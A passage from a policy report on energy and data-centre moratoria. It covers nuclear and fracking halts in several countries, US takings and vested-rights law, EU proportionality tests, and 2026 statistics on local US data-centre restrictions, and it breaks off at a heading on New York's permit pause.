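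California would probably have gained few reactors without the moratorium. American utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and 2005, mostly because costs rose and demand grew more slowly than expected. The moratorium did help stop at least one project, the two-reactor Sundesert plant, which San Diego's utility gave up in 1978. The Independent Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, calls the law a de facto ban on new nuclear power, and the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025) blames it for hurting the state's climate goals.

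California's politicians are now more worried about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045 than about storing spent fuel. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that he had signed a bill ordering an assessment of new nuclear plants (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026), but the bill does not lift the moratorium.

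### Stopping reactors after the money is spent

Most moratoria spare projects that are already under way. Austria and Spain stopped theirs, which left the owners with plants they could not use.

Austria had finished a reactor of about 700 MW at Zwentendorf when the government asked voters whether to start it. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted at resigning if voters rejected the plant, so some people may have voted against him more than against nuclear power. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the following month, and Zwentendorf has never produced nuclear electricity. Parliament added the ban to the constitution in 1999.

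Spain's government stopped work on five reactors in 1984: two at Lemóniz in the Basque Country, two at Valdecaballeros in the west, and a second unit at Trillo, east of Madrid. Demand was growing more slowly than the utilities had planned for, and the companies were deep in debt. The Basque separatist group ETA had also killed two senior engineers from the Lemóniz plant. The government let operating reactors keep running and companies finish two others, which opened in 1988.

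The five reactors stayed in limbo for ten years. A law of 1994 then abandoned them for good and set the compensation:

| Plant | Billion pesetas | Million euros |
|---|---|---|
| Lemóniz (two reactors) | 378 | 2,273 |
| Valdecaballeros (two reactors) | 340 | 2,044 |
| Trillo II | 11 | 66 |
| Total | 729 | 4,383 |

Electricity customers paid this through a charge of up to 3.54% of their bills. The utilities got their money early by selling their right to the payments to a fund in 1996, and customers then repaid the fund's investors with interest. By the time the charge ended in October 2015, 31 years after the halt, customers had paid about €5.7 billion, or roughly €130 for each person in Spain.

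The settlement was expensive, but it spread the cost thinly and gave the owners a reason to accept the decision. Germany and Canada had no such settlement ready when energy companies claimed compensation, Vattenfall for Germany's reactor phase-out and Lone Pine for Quebec's fracking ban.

### Sweden, Switzerland and Italy change their minds

Swedes voted on the future of nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power. Parliament then set a deadline of 2010 but allowed 12 reactors in the meantime. Sweden went from six operating reactors at the time of the vote to 12, and they soon supplied nearly half of its electricity.

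By 2010, only two of Sweden's 12 reactors had closed, both at Barsebäck. Parliament voted that year to let companies replace the other ten, and in 2023 it removed the limit on the number of reactors. Since 2010, owners have closed four of the ten because the reactors were losing money, and no new reactor has opened.

Switzerland's voters approved a ten-year moratorium in September 1990 and rejected a phase-out of nuclear power on the same day. The moratorium expired on schedule, and in 2003 voters refused to extend it. Companies applied to build three reactors in 2008, but the government suspended the applications after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In 2017 voters approved an energy law that banned new plants but let existing ones run as long as they were safe, according to Federalna's *Švicarski parlament podržao ukidanje zabrane izgradnje novih nuklearnih elektrana* (2026).

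The Swiss parliament voted on 18 June 2026 to lift the ban on new nuclear power plants, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). Opponents submitted more than 131,800 signatures for a referendum; they needed 50,000. The vote could take place on 28 February 2027, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026).

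The Swiss argument over nuclear power is largely about winter. The country had to import about 6,800 GWh in the winter of 2025–26, a fifth of the electricity it used. A 1 GW reactor running continuously for six months produces about 4,400 GWh, so about one and a half such reactors would fill the gap. Supporters of nuclear power add that the gap will widen as old reactors close. Opponents answer that solar panels already produce more than 2,000 GWh in winter and that money spent on reactors is not available for renewables. The construction timeline supports the opponents' case, since a reactor approved after a vote in 2027 would be unlikely to produce anything before the late 2030s.

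In 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on details of nuclear policy, such as payments to towns that hosted a plant. The ballot did not include the question of whether to abandon nuclear power, but politicians took the result as a rejection of it. The last two of Italy's four nuclear plants closed in 1990.

A later government, led by Silvio Berlusconi, planned to build reactors again and faced another referendum just after Fukushima. In March 2011 it declared a moratorium of at least a year to avoid a permanent halt. Berlusconi openly explained that a vote so soon after the accident would have ruled out nuclear power for many years. The vote went ahead in June anyway, and 94% rejected new reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026).

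Italian referendums of this kind can repeal a law but can't stop parliament from passing a new one years later. In June 2026 the lower house voted 155 to 86 for a return to nuclear power, and the Senate agreed in September, 81 to 51. The new law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, according to *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026). It does not authorise any reactors. A group of French and Italian companies hopes to have a reactor running by 2035, 45 years after the last plants closed.

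### Fracking in France, New York and England

Shale is a dense rock that holds gas in tiny pores. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company drills into the shale and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure, according to Imperial College London's *Why shale gas is not the right answer*. The pressure cracks the rock, the sand keeps the cracks open, and gas flows up the well. Opponents worry about polluted water, heavy traffic, climate change and small earthquakes.

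France banned fracking by statute in July 2011, before it had produced any shale gas. Companies with exploration permits had two months to declare which methods they would use, and the government then cancelled three permits. In 2017 parliament set 2040 as the end date for nearly all French oil and gas production.

In July 2008 New York State's governor ordered an environmental review of fracking with large volumes of water, and officials issued no permits for it while the review continued. They published two drafts, received tens of thousands of comments and asked the health department for its own assessment. In December 2014, almost six and a half years after the review began, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban. It became formal in 2015, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2020.

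New York's review had no deadline, so the state did not have to defend a ban until the halt was years old. By then the price of gas had also roughly halved, so the state was giving up less than it would have in 2008. New York's 2026 order on data centres is open-ended in the same way.

England halted fracking in November 2019, after operations by the energy company Cuadrilla caused earthquakes in Lancashire. LSE's *What are the potential reserves of shale gas in the UK?* reports that the regulator could not rule out larger earthquakes that would cause unacceptable damage. The government said it would presume against any further consents "until compelling new evidence" addressed its concerns. Drill or Drop (2022), a news site on British onshore drilling, notes that the government never defined such evidence.

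Liz Truss's government lifted the halt on 22 September 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Hart Energy reports that ministers called a stronger energy supply an "absolute priority". The exit condition had not been met, since the British Geological Survey concluded in a report published the same day that scientists needed to do more work on the earthquake risk.

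The halt rested on a minister's written statement, so it was easy to lift and just as easy to restore. Truss resigned the day after a chaotic House of Commons vote on fracking, during which MPs reportedly manhandled colleagues. Rishi Sunak restored the halt on his second day as prime minister, and the business secretary confirmed it on 27 October in Shapps (2022), *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration*.

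Friends of the Earth complains in *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* that the pause on fracking is still not in law. On 4 November 2026 the government introduced a bill that aims to block fracking permanently (Holder, 2026, *Energy Independence Bill*). The bill had only just begun its passage through the Commons that day (UK Parliament, 2026, *Energy Independence Bill*).

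Even a permanent ban may leave some fracking legal. Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) reports that an energy minister confirmed in September that the government would not ban fracking that uses smaller volumes of fluid. Northern Ireland avoided this problem by acting earlier, at the licensing stage. On 30 November its assembly voted to abolish the power to license onshore oil and gas production, according to 4NI's *Assembly Backs Onshore Oil And Gas Bill* (2026).

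### What replaced the halted energy?

The best evidence comes from Germany, which closed reactors that were already running. It had 17 before Fukushima, shut eight in 2011 and closed the last three in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records to estimate what would have happened without the phase-out. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's output from conditions such as demand and fuel prices, then compared its predictions with and without the closed reactors.

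Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. In an early version of the paper, the researchers put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, or nearly $8 million per death. In the published article, they put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. In both versions, they concluded that the cost was well above any plausible saving from fewer accidents and less waste.

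The result depends heavily on the value placed on a life, and people who give a rare catastrophe more weight than its average cost would reject the comparison. It also assumes that the phase-out did not affect the growth of wind and solar power. If the phase-out led politicians to expand renewables faster, the true cost was lower.

A halt on new reactors gives utilities time to choose a replacement, since a blocked reactor might not have opened for ten years. When a running reactor closes, the grid needs other power that same hour, and the plants with output to spare usually burn coal or gas. The German figures are for closures of running reactors, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of California's or Switzerland's ban on new ones.

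Places that halted nuclear power have turned to very different sources of electricity. Austrian utilities built a coal plant at Dürnrohr, near the unused reactor. Italy relied heavily on imports, becoming one of Europe's largest consumers of its neighbours' nuclear power. In California, renewables rose from about 49% of in-state generation in 2020 to 70% in 2025, according to Penn, but the state also imports about a quarter of its electricity. Some comes from Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona that Californian utilities partly own. The utilities had planned to invest in it before the moratorium, so their stake isn't clear evidence that the moratorium pushed nuclear generation out of state, but the law didn't prevent the investment.

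Fracking bans did not reduce demand for gas. New York kept burning it, much of it from Pennsylvania, where companies were fracking the same layer of shale. France and Britain had no commercial shale gas production to replace and kept importing fuel. The bans still prevented earthquakes and water pollution at home, but halting production was a weak way to cut emissions unless demand also fell.

### Why do some halts last?

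The conditions set for ending a halt only partly explain how long it lasts. They determine what happens if politicians do nothing, but they rarely stop a government that wants to act. Switzerland's moratorium ended on its set date, and New York's, which depended on a review, lasted until the state replaced it with a ban. But English ministers lifted their halt without meeting its condition, and Wisconsin repealed its law while the waste problem was still unsolved.

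The size of a public vote is an even poorer guide to how long a halt lasts. Austrians rejected nuclear power by less than one percentage point, and that decision has held for 48 years, while Italy's parliament overrode a 94% vote against nuclear power after 15 years. The right to demand another vote may matter more. Swedish legislators could drop the phase-out without a new referendum, but Swiss opponents of nuclear power can force one on any law that lifts the ban.

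More of the cases are consistent with weak economics. A halt meets little resistance if companies would not have built much anyway, and what happened after several halts ended offers some evidence of this. No company applied to build a reactor in Switzerland until eight years after its moratorium expired. Sweden has allowed new reactors since 2011, but none have been built. England lifted its fracking halt for five weeks in 2022, which was too short to reveal much because a company could hardly have obtained new permits in that time.

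The strength of the existing nuclear industry helps to explain why Sweden abandoned its phase-out while Austria kept its ban. Sweden's phase-out threatened nearly half of the country's electricity and the owners, workers and host towns of 12 reactors. Austria had one plant, which had never earned any money. California also fits this explanation, because the operator of Diablo Canyon won more years for its own reactors while the ban on new ones stayed in place. Germany is the main exception, because it closed a large, working industry.

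This list covers only nine halts, and people tend to remember the ones that lasted. England's earlier pause on fracking, also prompted by earthquakes in Lancashire, began in 2011 and ended the next year. If the list included more cases like this, the typical halt would be shorter.

The economics may also be changing. Italy's government justified its return to nuclear power partly by the electricity that data centres and electric transport will need, and a new state study has encouraged California's utilities. Switzerland could provide the clearest test. If voters lift the ban in 2027 and no company applies to build a reactor, cost was probably a larger obstacle than the ban.

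## When do courts overturn a halt, and who pays compensation?

Voters and politicians ended most of the nuclear and fracking halts that did end. A landowner or developer can try to end one sooner by suing, and many American developers began doing so in 2026. They can argue that the government took their property, that their project had already earned the right to go ahead, or that officials lacked the power or the evidence to impose a halt. In Europe they can also argue that a limit restricts a service more than necessary. Developers who win usually get an exemption or force a new vote, and they get compensation much less often.

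### When is a moratorium a taking?

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, so officials who seize land for a road must pay the owner. It is less clear when a rule that only limits how owners use their land goes far enough to count as a taking. The leading decision on moratoria is the US Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

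Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, is famous for its clear water. Building around the lake covered the ground with asphalt and concrete, so more rain ran off into the water, carrying nutrients that feed algae. In 1980 the two states told a regional agency to write environmental standards and then a new land-use plan, but the agency soon realised it could not meet the schedule. From August 1981 it stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land. When the plan was still not ready two years later, the agency imposed a second, stricter moratorium, which lasted until April 1984. The two halts lasted 32 months in total. About 400 owners of vacant lots and an association representing some 2,000 owners sued.

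The owners wanted an automatic rule that a government must pay whenever it bars all economic use of land, however briefly. They relied on an earlier case, Lucas, in which the Supreme Court held that a rule permanently removing all economic use of land normally requires compensation. A 95% loss would not trigger that automatic rule. Lucas had bought two building lots in South Carolina for $975,000, and a later state law made them worthless. A trial court ordered compensation of $1,232,387.50, the value of the land plus interest.

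The Court voted six to three not to extend that rule to the Tahoe moratoria. The owners had treated the 32 months as a separate piece of property that the agency had taken in full. The majority called this reasoning circular, because it would make any delay a total taking of the period it covered, even an ordinary wait for a building permit. The Court instead considered the property as a whole, including the years after the halt.

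A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a site is worth $10 million, earns nothing during a halt, and is worth the same $10 million when the halt ends. If the owner discounts future money by 5% a year, the site's value on the day the halt begins is:

| Length of halt | Value on the first day | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $9.5 million | 5% |
| 32 months | $8.8 million | 12% |
| Ten years | $6.1 million | 39% |
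| Permanent, with no other use | $0 | 100% |

The real loss may be larger if a tenant goes elsewhere. But a data-centre moratorium usually bars only one use, and the owner can still build a warehouse or sell to somebody who will. Even a permanent ban on data centres would therefore seldom meet the test from the Lucas case.

To decide whether an owner is owed compensation, courts weigh, without a set formula, three factors from a 1978 case about Penn Central, a railway company: how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. According to CP&DR, a publication on Californian planning, this test usually favours the government.

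The Tahoe ruling is narrower than it may look. The owners challenged the moratoria in general and did not appeal the trial judge's finding that they would lose under the three-factor test, so the Court never decided whether an individual owner with a large loss and a well-founded plan could have won. It also accepted that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", and it mentioned that a "series of rolling moratoria" could amount to a permanent taking. The trial judge's findings that the agency had worked diligently and in good faith helped the agency's case.

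The three dissenting judges thought the halt had lasted almost six years. California sued on the day the agency adopted its 1984 plan because it considered the plan too weak. A court order then blocked the plan until the agency replaced it in 1987, and the new plan still barred building on sensitive land. The majority counted only the two moratoria because the later restrictions were not part of the case before it, though some owners still could not build in 1987.

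The majority also had practical reasons. If governments had to pay during every moratorium, planners would rush their work or stop using moratoria. Rushed plans would disadvantage owners who are less organised or know less about planning. A moratorium that applies to everyone also makes it less likely that one owner bears a burden the public should share. That last reason is weaker when a single project prompts the moratorium. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal lawsuits in which developers in several places allege that new moratoria expressly target them.

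If a court finds a taking, the government that imposed the rule pays. Even if it repeals the rule, it still owes compensation for the period the rule applied. For the 32-month halt in the example, that would be roughly $1.2 million. A small county would have to pay this from its own budget, whereas Spain could spread the cost of its abandoned reactors over every electricity bill in the country.

### When has a project earned the right to finish?

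A developer has a "vested right" when the law allows it to complete a project under existing rules even if the government later changes them. In some American states, the right vests when the developer files a complete application, and in others only when the developer has a permit and has spent substantial money relying on it. The agreement between California and Nevada that led to the Tahoe moratoria had its own temporary limits on building, which did not apply to rights that had already vested.

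A dispute in Nashville, Tennessee, shows how this can defeat a moratorium. DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, wants to build a data centre next to the city's zoo. It applied before the council passed new data-centre rules in late July 2026. The council also passed a moratorium on permits, and the company sued in August, Akers reported in *DC BLOX Sues Metro Over Data Center Moratorium*.

The moratorium has since expired, and the city must process applications again. Joey Hargis, the zoning administrator, concluded that state law on vested rights required the city to judge the project by the older rules, which allowed it. "You can't change the rules midstream," Hargis, who admitted disliking the outcome, told the zoning appeals board on 3 December. The zoo and a council member had challenged that conclusion. Elliott (2026), in *Nashville Zoo-area data center faces setback, but another appeal awaits*,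 describes the latest stage as a setback for the data centre, with another appeal to come.

If Hargis is right about the law, the moratorium could delay the project but could not bring it under the new rules, because the date of the application would determine which rules apply. A council in a state with this rule has a strong reason to act before developers file, as Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer did with their overnight freezes.

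Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a one-year moratorium in February after a developer proposed a 750 MW project for cryptocurrency mining. According to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*, the developer had spent $11 million on the plan, and a state judge exempted it from the moratorium.

The sum is less than $15,000 per megawatt, which is small for a project of that size. Building a data centre can cost around $10 million per megawatt, although a mine is cheaper. If early spending on that scale were enough to protect a project, a developer could protect a very large site for a fraction of 1% of its final cost. If courts also required a permit, councils would have more time to react.

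### Did officials have the power and the evidence?

A developer with no vested right can still challenge the moratorium itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* describes claims such as officials exceeding their authority or violating due process and equal protection. The table lists five disputes from 2026, two of which never reached a judge.

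| Place | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | Court | Moratorium struck down |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | State judge | One developer exempted |
| Nashville, Tennessee | Federal judge | Developer's suit dismissed, though it may try again |
| Logan County, Illinois | State's attorney | Moratorium declared invalid |
| Forsyth County, North Carolina | County commissioners | Proposal rejected on legal advice |

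Imperial County imposed an emergency moratorium to give officials time to study large data centres. California requires emergency measures to be supported by evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and the court found too little evidence of one (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). Wanting time to study a future harm is a good reason for an ordinary moratorium, but it suggests that officials do not yet know of an immediate threat.

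The planners at Lake Tahoe had far better evidence. Observers had noticed the lake losing clarity since the 1950s, and the trial judge accepted that it would turn green if building continued. Few counties could have comparable records for data centres, most of which are new or not yet built. But counties could use a utility's forecast of a shortage, or measurements of noise and water use at an existing site.

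Even after the ruling in Imperial County, the disputed data centre has to pass an environmental review before it can be built, and the county is drafting another moratorium to meet the court's objections. A county that loses for lack of evidence can gather more and try again, so the developer may have gained only a few months.

DC BLOX's suit in Nashville included claims that depended on its property rights. The judge dismissed the suit partly because the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The Constitution protects people against losing property without fair procedures, so a developer who relies on that protection must first show that it has property to lose. Land counts, and so can a permit or a vested right, but the mere hope of getting a permit generally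 does not.

The judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the moratorium while the case continued. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, reports that the company had 21 days to refile some of its claims more clearly. The city won, but the ruling does not establish that the moratorium was lawful.

For a short moratorium, the decision on an injunction may matter more than the final judgment. The Tahoe owners' lawsuit lasted 18 years. Nashville's moratorium expired less than two months after the judge refused to suspend it, long before any appeal could have finished. A government that avoids an injunction can usually keep a halt of a few months in place until it expires, even if its legal case is doubtful, though it may still face a compensation claim afterwards.

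Claims of unequal treatment look weaker than claims that a county lacked legal authority or skipped a required step. American courts generally let a government treat one kind of business differently if it has any rational reason, and a very large demand for electricity is an obvious one. Claims about authority or procedure do not depend on how reasonable the county's worries were.

Legal risk can also stop a moratorium before anyone sues. In Logan County, the board approved a 12-month halt in May 2026, but the local state's attorney declared it invalid. That put officials on track to consider a $5 billion data centre proposed by Hut 8 as early as August (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). Forsyth County's commissioners rejected a moratorium that autumn after their attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal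 over legal concerns*).

These disputes are a poor guide to how often moratoria fail, because most local laws restricting data centres have not been tested in court. Developers sue when they have money at stake and a good chance of winning, so the record makes moratoria look weaker than they are. It also omits moratoria that officials dropped on legal advice, which hides some failures.

### Why California's stated purpose mattered

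A court can overturn a state's moratorium, even one backed by good evidence, if federal law reserves the subject for the national government. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government controls radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a power plant and whether it is worth the cost. Utilities challenging California's 1976 moratorium on new nuclear plants argued that the law, which concerned nuclear waste, was really a safety rule.

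The Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1983, accepting the state's explanation that the problem was economic. Without a permanent place for spent fuel, a plant could run out of storage and have to shut down, leaving customers with unpredictable costs. The Court said a state moratorium based on radiation safety would have been invalid.

The judges did not investigate each legislator's motives, which helped California because many of the law's supporters were surely worried about radiation as well as electricity bills. The same halt could have failed if the state had given a different purpose for it.

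The ruling was about one federal law, so it does not give states a general right to halt projects for economic reasons. A state that wants to stop another kind of facility must check what Congress has reserved for the federal government in that field. But the case shows why the findings at the start of a moratorium deserve as much care as the ban itself, because a weak explanation is much easier for a legislature to fix before the vote than for its lawyers to fix afterwards.

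### The European test of necessity and proportionality

European governments must also explain their limits, but under different rules. The EU's Services Directive protects companies' freedom to offer services in any member state. In a 2018 case from the Dutch town of Appingedam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that shops provide a service, so a zoning plan that keeps them out of an area must satisfy the directive.

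Haarlemmermeer hired a consultancy, BRO, to test its planned limits on data centres. The draft, BRO's *Dienstenrichtlijn, onderbouwing parapluplan datacenters gemeente Haarlemmermeer* (2020), concludes that the directive probably applies to data centres too, although there was no specific case law. A restriction must then pass three tests:

- **Non-discrimination:** the rule does not depend on a company's nationality or where it has its registered office.
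- **Necessity:** an important public interest justifies the rule.
- **Proportionality:** the rule helps to achieve its aim, applies consistently, and goes no further than needed.

The municipality planned to limit both floor space and power in three business parks, and to bar new data centres nearly everywhere else.

| Business park | Maximum floor space (m²) | Maximum power (MVA) |
|---|---|---|
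| PolanenPark | 80,000 | 100 |
| Corneliahoeve | 55,000 | 100 |
| Schiphol-Rijk | 175,000 | 350 |
| Total | 310,000 | 550 |

The limits clearly passed the non-discrimination test, since they applied equally to Dutch and foreign companies. BRO used forecasts to show that they were also necessary. Data centres were expected to need 110.3 hectares by 2030, but the designated parks had only 32.9 hectares left, so without limits other firms would find hardly any room. Data centres' power demand was expected to grow by 697 MVA. One large substation supplies 100 to 300 MVA and covers about seven football pitches, so that growth alone would require three to seven large substations.

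A court can check such figures, which are more specific than a general wish to study an industry. But forecasts of data-centre demand are often too high, as Amsterdam's experience with its power budget suggests, and a developer could fairly ask how much of the 110 hectares companies were likely to build on.

The argument on proportionality is weaker. BRO concludes that no milder measure would work, mainly because a zoning plan is the only binding way to control how owners use land. That explains why the municipality needed a zoning plan, but not why it needed these particular limits. A cap on power alone, for example, might have protected the grid while leaving developers a wider choice of sites. The municipality could answer that such a cap would not have saved enough land for other businesses, but it would need to compare the two options. Partly because of objections, the municipality introduced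 its policy in stages and left the limits on floor space and the clustering of sites for later.

The economic purpose that saved California's law could make a halt harder to defend in Europe, because EU courts do not accept a purely economic aim as a reason to restrict a service. Haarlemmermeer came close to such an aim when it said it wanted to keep room for a balanced mix of businesses, in the interest of the local and national economy. Preventing an overloaded grid and protecting residents' surroundings are safer reasons.

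A cap also creates a fixed number of permits that several companies may want, so the municipality must give all of them a fair chance to compete. It may still grant permits in order of application if it publishes the amount available, the procedure, the application period and the criteria in good time. BRO recommends a waiting list and a public count of permits already granted. The directive normally requires scarce permits to be temporary, but this makes little sense for a building permit, which has served its purpose once the building is finished.

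### What helps a halt to survive?

The governments that lost in 2026 mostly lost on points they could have dealt with before the vote. Imperial County used an emergency power without enough proof of an emergency. Chatham County tried to stop a project on which a developer had already spent millions. Neither ruling suggests that a county can never pause data centres.

A set end date is the best protection against paying compensation, provided officials do the promised work in the meantime. The Tahoe agency missed its deadlines and still won, because the trial judge believed it had tried to meet them. A council that kept renewing a one-year moratorium without producing any new rules would have a much weaker case.

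Exempting advanced projects from a moratorium removes the plaintiffs with the best cases, but those projects are often the ones that caused the alarm. A council that wants to stop one of them is more likely to succeed by refusing it on ordinary grounds, such as an inadequate environmental review, than by relying on the moratorium.

A council that imposes a halt quickly can stop developers from filing applications under the old rules, but it has less time to collect evidence, and an emergency measure needs more evidence than an ordinary one. Dutch law avoids much of this conflict by letting a council freeze applications as soon as it starts work on a new plan. Most American councils have no equivalent power, so they need to start collecting evidence before the first large application arrives.

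## Do local and state moratoria in the United States stop data centres?

American data centres are less likely to have broken ground in counties that restricted them early, but mostly because companies announced the projects in those counties recently. Local moratoria often cover only future applications. New York and Oregon have also halted state permits, but both did so in the second half of 2026, so there are no results yet.

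### From 11 restrictions to 603

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) lists 2,191 data-centre projects and matches them with 603 local moratoria and other restrictions in 445 counties. Local governments adopted 11 of these between 2017 and 2024, 58 in 2025 and 534 in the first ten months of 2026. The counties make up 14% of the national total, but often a single city or township adopted the restriction rather than the county itself.

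On 3 November 2026, voters in 39 places answered 42 ballot questions about data centres and took the restrictive side every time, with a median of 77% of the vote. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match with presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. Restrictions won the support of 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump had won 77%, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 65%. These majorities don't measure national opinion, because a town with no dispute over data centres has little reason to hold a vote.

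### What a council does with six months

Most local halts are pauses while officials write standards, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). They typically last six to twelve months. Birmingham, Alabama, is a fairly ordinary case. Residents heard that a company was planning a large data centre and pressed the council to act. After a public hearing on 3 March 2026, the council voted unanimously to stop taking applications for 180 days for sites of 20 MW or more.

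Two projects already seeking permits, an expansion by DC BLOX and an AI centre by Nebius, stayed under the old rules. The pause gave residents a say over later projects but did not help opponents of those two. Independence, Missouri, also exempted a Nebius project when it paused new data centres and battery storage.

During the pause, officials collect information and draft zoning rules. They can borrow heavily from the 17 published guides and model ordinances that *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* lists (Jackson and Bernard, 2026). Cuyahoga County, Ohio, tells local officials how to recognise a data centre that a developer describes as "light industrial" or a "technology park". The signs include a large parcel of land, heavy demand for power and water, and an applicant that is a limited liability company.

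When a moratorium's term ends, the council can adopt new rules, extend the pause or let it lapse. In Miklian's records, 502 of the 603 restrictions were still active and unchanged in October 2026. Governments had extended 46, replaced 30, let 19 expire and rescinded six. Few restrictions have ended without a replacement, but most are less than a year old.

### Why most of these counties had no project

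Of the 445 counties with a restriction, 256 (58%) had no data-centre project on record, compared with 78% of all American counties. Counties with a project were nearly three times as likely to have a restriction as those without one (27%, compared with 10%).

A council with no proposed project still has good reasons to adopt a moratorium. It can easily copy a neighbour's ordinance, and it avoids a dispute over vested rights because no developer has applied yet. Some of the 256 counties may also have had projects that were not yet public, since developers often settle land, power and tax terms in private before they announce anything. In Waterloo, Iowa, the city had promised a developer a $1 site and lower taxes before residents found out. The residents pressed for a pause, and the council adopted one.

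Where companies announced a project, councils that adopted restrictions usually did so soon afterwards. In an average month, about one county in 1,000 adopted its first restriction. In the six months starting with an announcement, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, which adds up to roughly one extra county in ten adopting a restriction. After that, the increase fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 points. Only 33 of the 274 counties in this comparison adopted a restriction in those first six months.

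Local news coverage seems to help residents find out about projects in time. Journalists had reported on a project by the month of its announcement in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets and 40% of counties with fewer. However, counties with and without such early coverage later adopted restrictions at almost the same rate.

### Do restrictions spread between neighbours?

The raw figures suggest that restrictions spread between neighbouring counties that share an opposition group. Miklian found that in the three months after a county adopted a restriction, neighbours with the same opposition group adopted their own in five of 54 monthly observations, or 9%. The average across all counties and months was about 0.1%.

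But that average covers nearly a decade, and almost all restrictions date from 2026, when counties everywhere were adopting them. Comparing counties in the same state and month is fairer. In that comparison, the monthly rate was 5.8 points higher for counties with such a neighbour (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 12.7) and 1.4 points higher for counties that shared a group but no border (−0.2 to 3.0), though both intervals include zero.

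The records of which groups worked where are also poor. In a check of 100 records, the evidence fully supported the named group's involvement in only seven and partly supported it in ten. Councils probably copy each other, as they do with other ordinances, but these data can't establish that.

### Fewer construction starts, but mostly newer projects

To see whether restrictions stop construction, Miklian examined 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, a government in the county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it. The table compares these projects with the other 788. The last column compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for size.

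| Projects | Number | Started by October 2026 | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | −7.9 |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 (24%) | −1.4 |
| Early restriction, no earlier opposition recorded | 39 | 1 (3%) | −20.2 |

The raw gap of 31 points shrinks to 8 after adjustment because companies announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026 and had at most ten months to break ground on them. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from −16.8 to +2.0, so restrictions may have had no effect.

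In the last two rows, almost the whole difference comes from the 39 projects in counties with no recorded opposition before the vote. This is surprising because, if protest made restrictions stronger, construction should have been rarest where residents had organised first. The gap between projects in counties with and without recorded opposition is statistically significant (18.8 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1).

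Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something specific to oppose, but by then a moratorium on new applications often comes too late. That fits Birmingham well. It would also mean that a moratorium is more effective when passed early, with little public attention, than after opposition has grown. Another possibility is that projects without opponents were less advanced, perhaps no more than an option on some land, and would not have started by October anyway. The comparison adjusts for a project's age and size but not for how far its developer had got with land, permits and finance.

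The matching may also understate the effect of restrictions, because a project counts as restricted if any government in its county acted, even a town 20 miles away with no power over the site. Only 39 of the 175 matches between a project and a restriction involve a county government. Excluding the exempted Nebius project in Independence moves the estimate to −8.8 points, though the interval still includes zero.

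Miklian also concludes that residents do best if they act within six months of an announcement. The main comparison doesn't test this directly, because the 788 other projects include some in counties that acted late and some in counties that never acted.

### Did the restrictions cause the cancellations?

Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects with early restrictions (22%) and 71 of the other 788 (9%). The order of events makes this much weaker evidence than it first appears:

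- The restriction came first in eight cases.
- Both came in the same month in six cases.
- The cancellation came first in ten cases.

Developers cancelled eight of the 110 projects (7%) in a later month than the restriction, which is no higher than the 9% cancellation rate elsewhere. Including cancellations in the same month as the restriction raises the figure to 13%. Some of these cancellations may have come earlier, because nine of the 24 dates are only the month in which someone reported the decision. The 9% is also an imperfect comparison, because the other projects have had longer to fail.

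A council may well restrict data centres because of a project that already has problems with finance or a grid connection. At least some of the cancellations are therefore due to weak projects rather than to the restrictions. A few restrictions probably did stop a project, but the national figures don't show which.

Above all, it is too early to tell. Of the 110 projects, 68 had neither started nor been abandoned by October 2026. Only 15 had been public for a full year. All of them will have been public for at least a year by the end of 2027, and repeating the comparison then would be far more informative.

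### New York's permit pause

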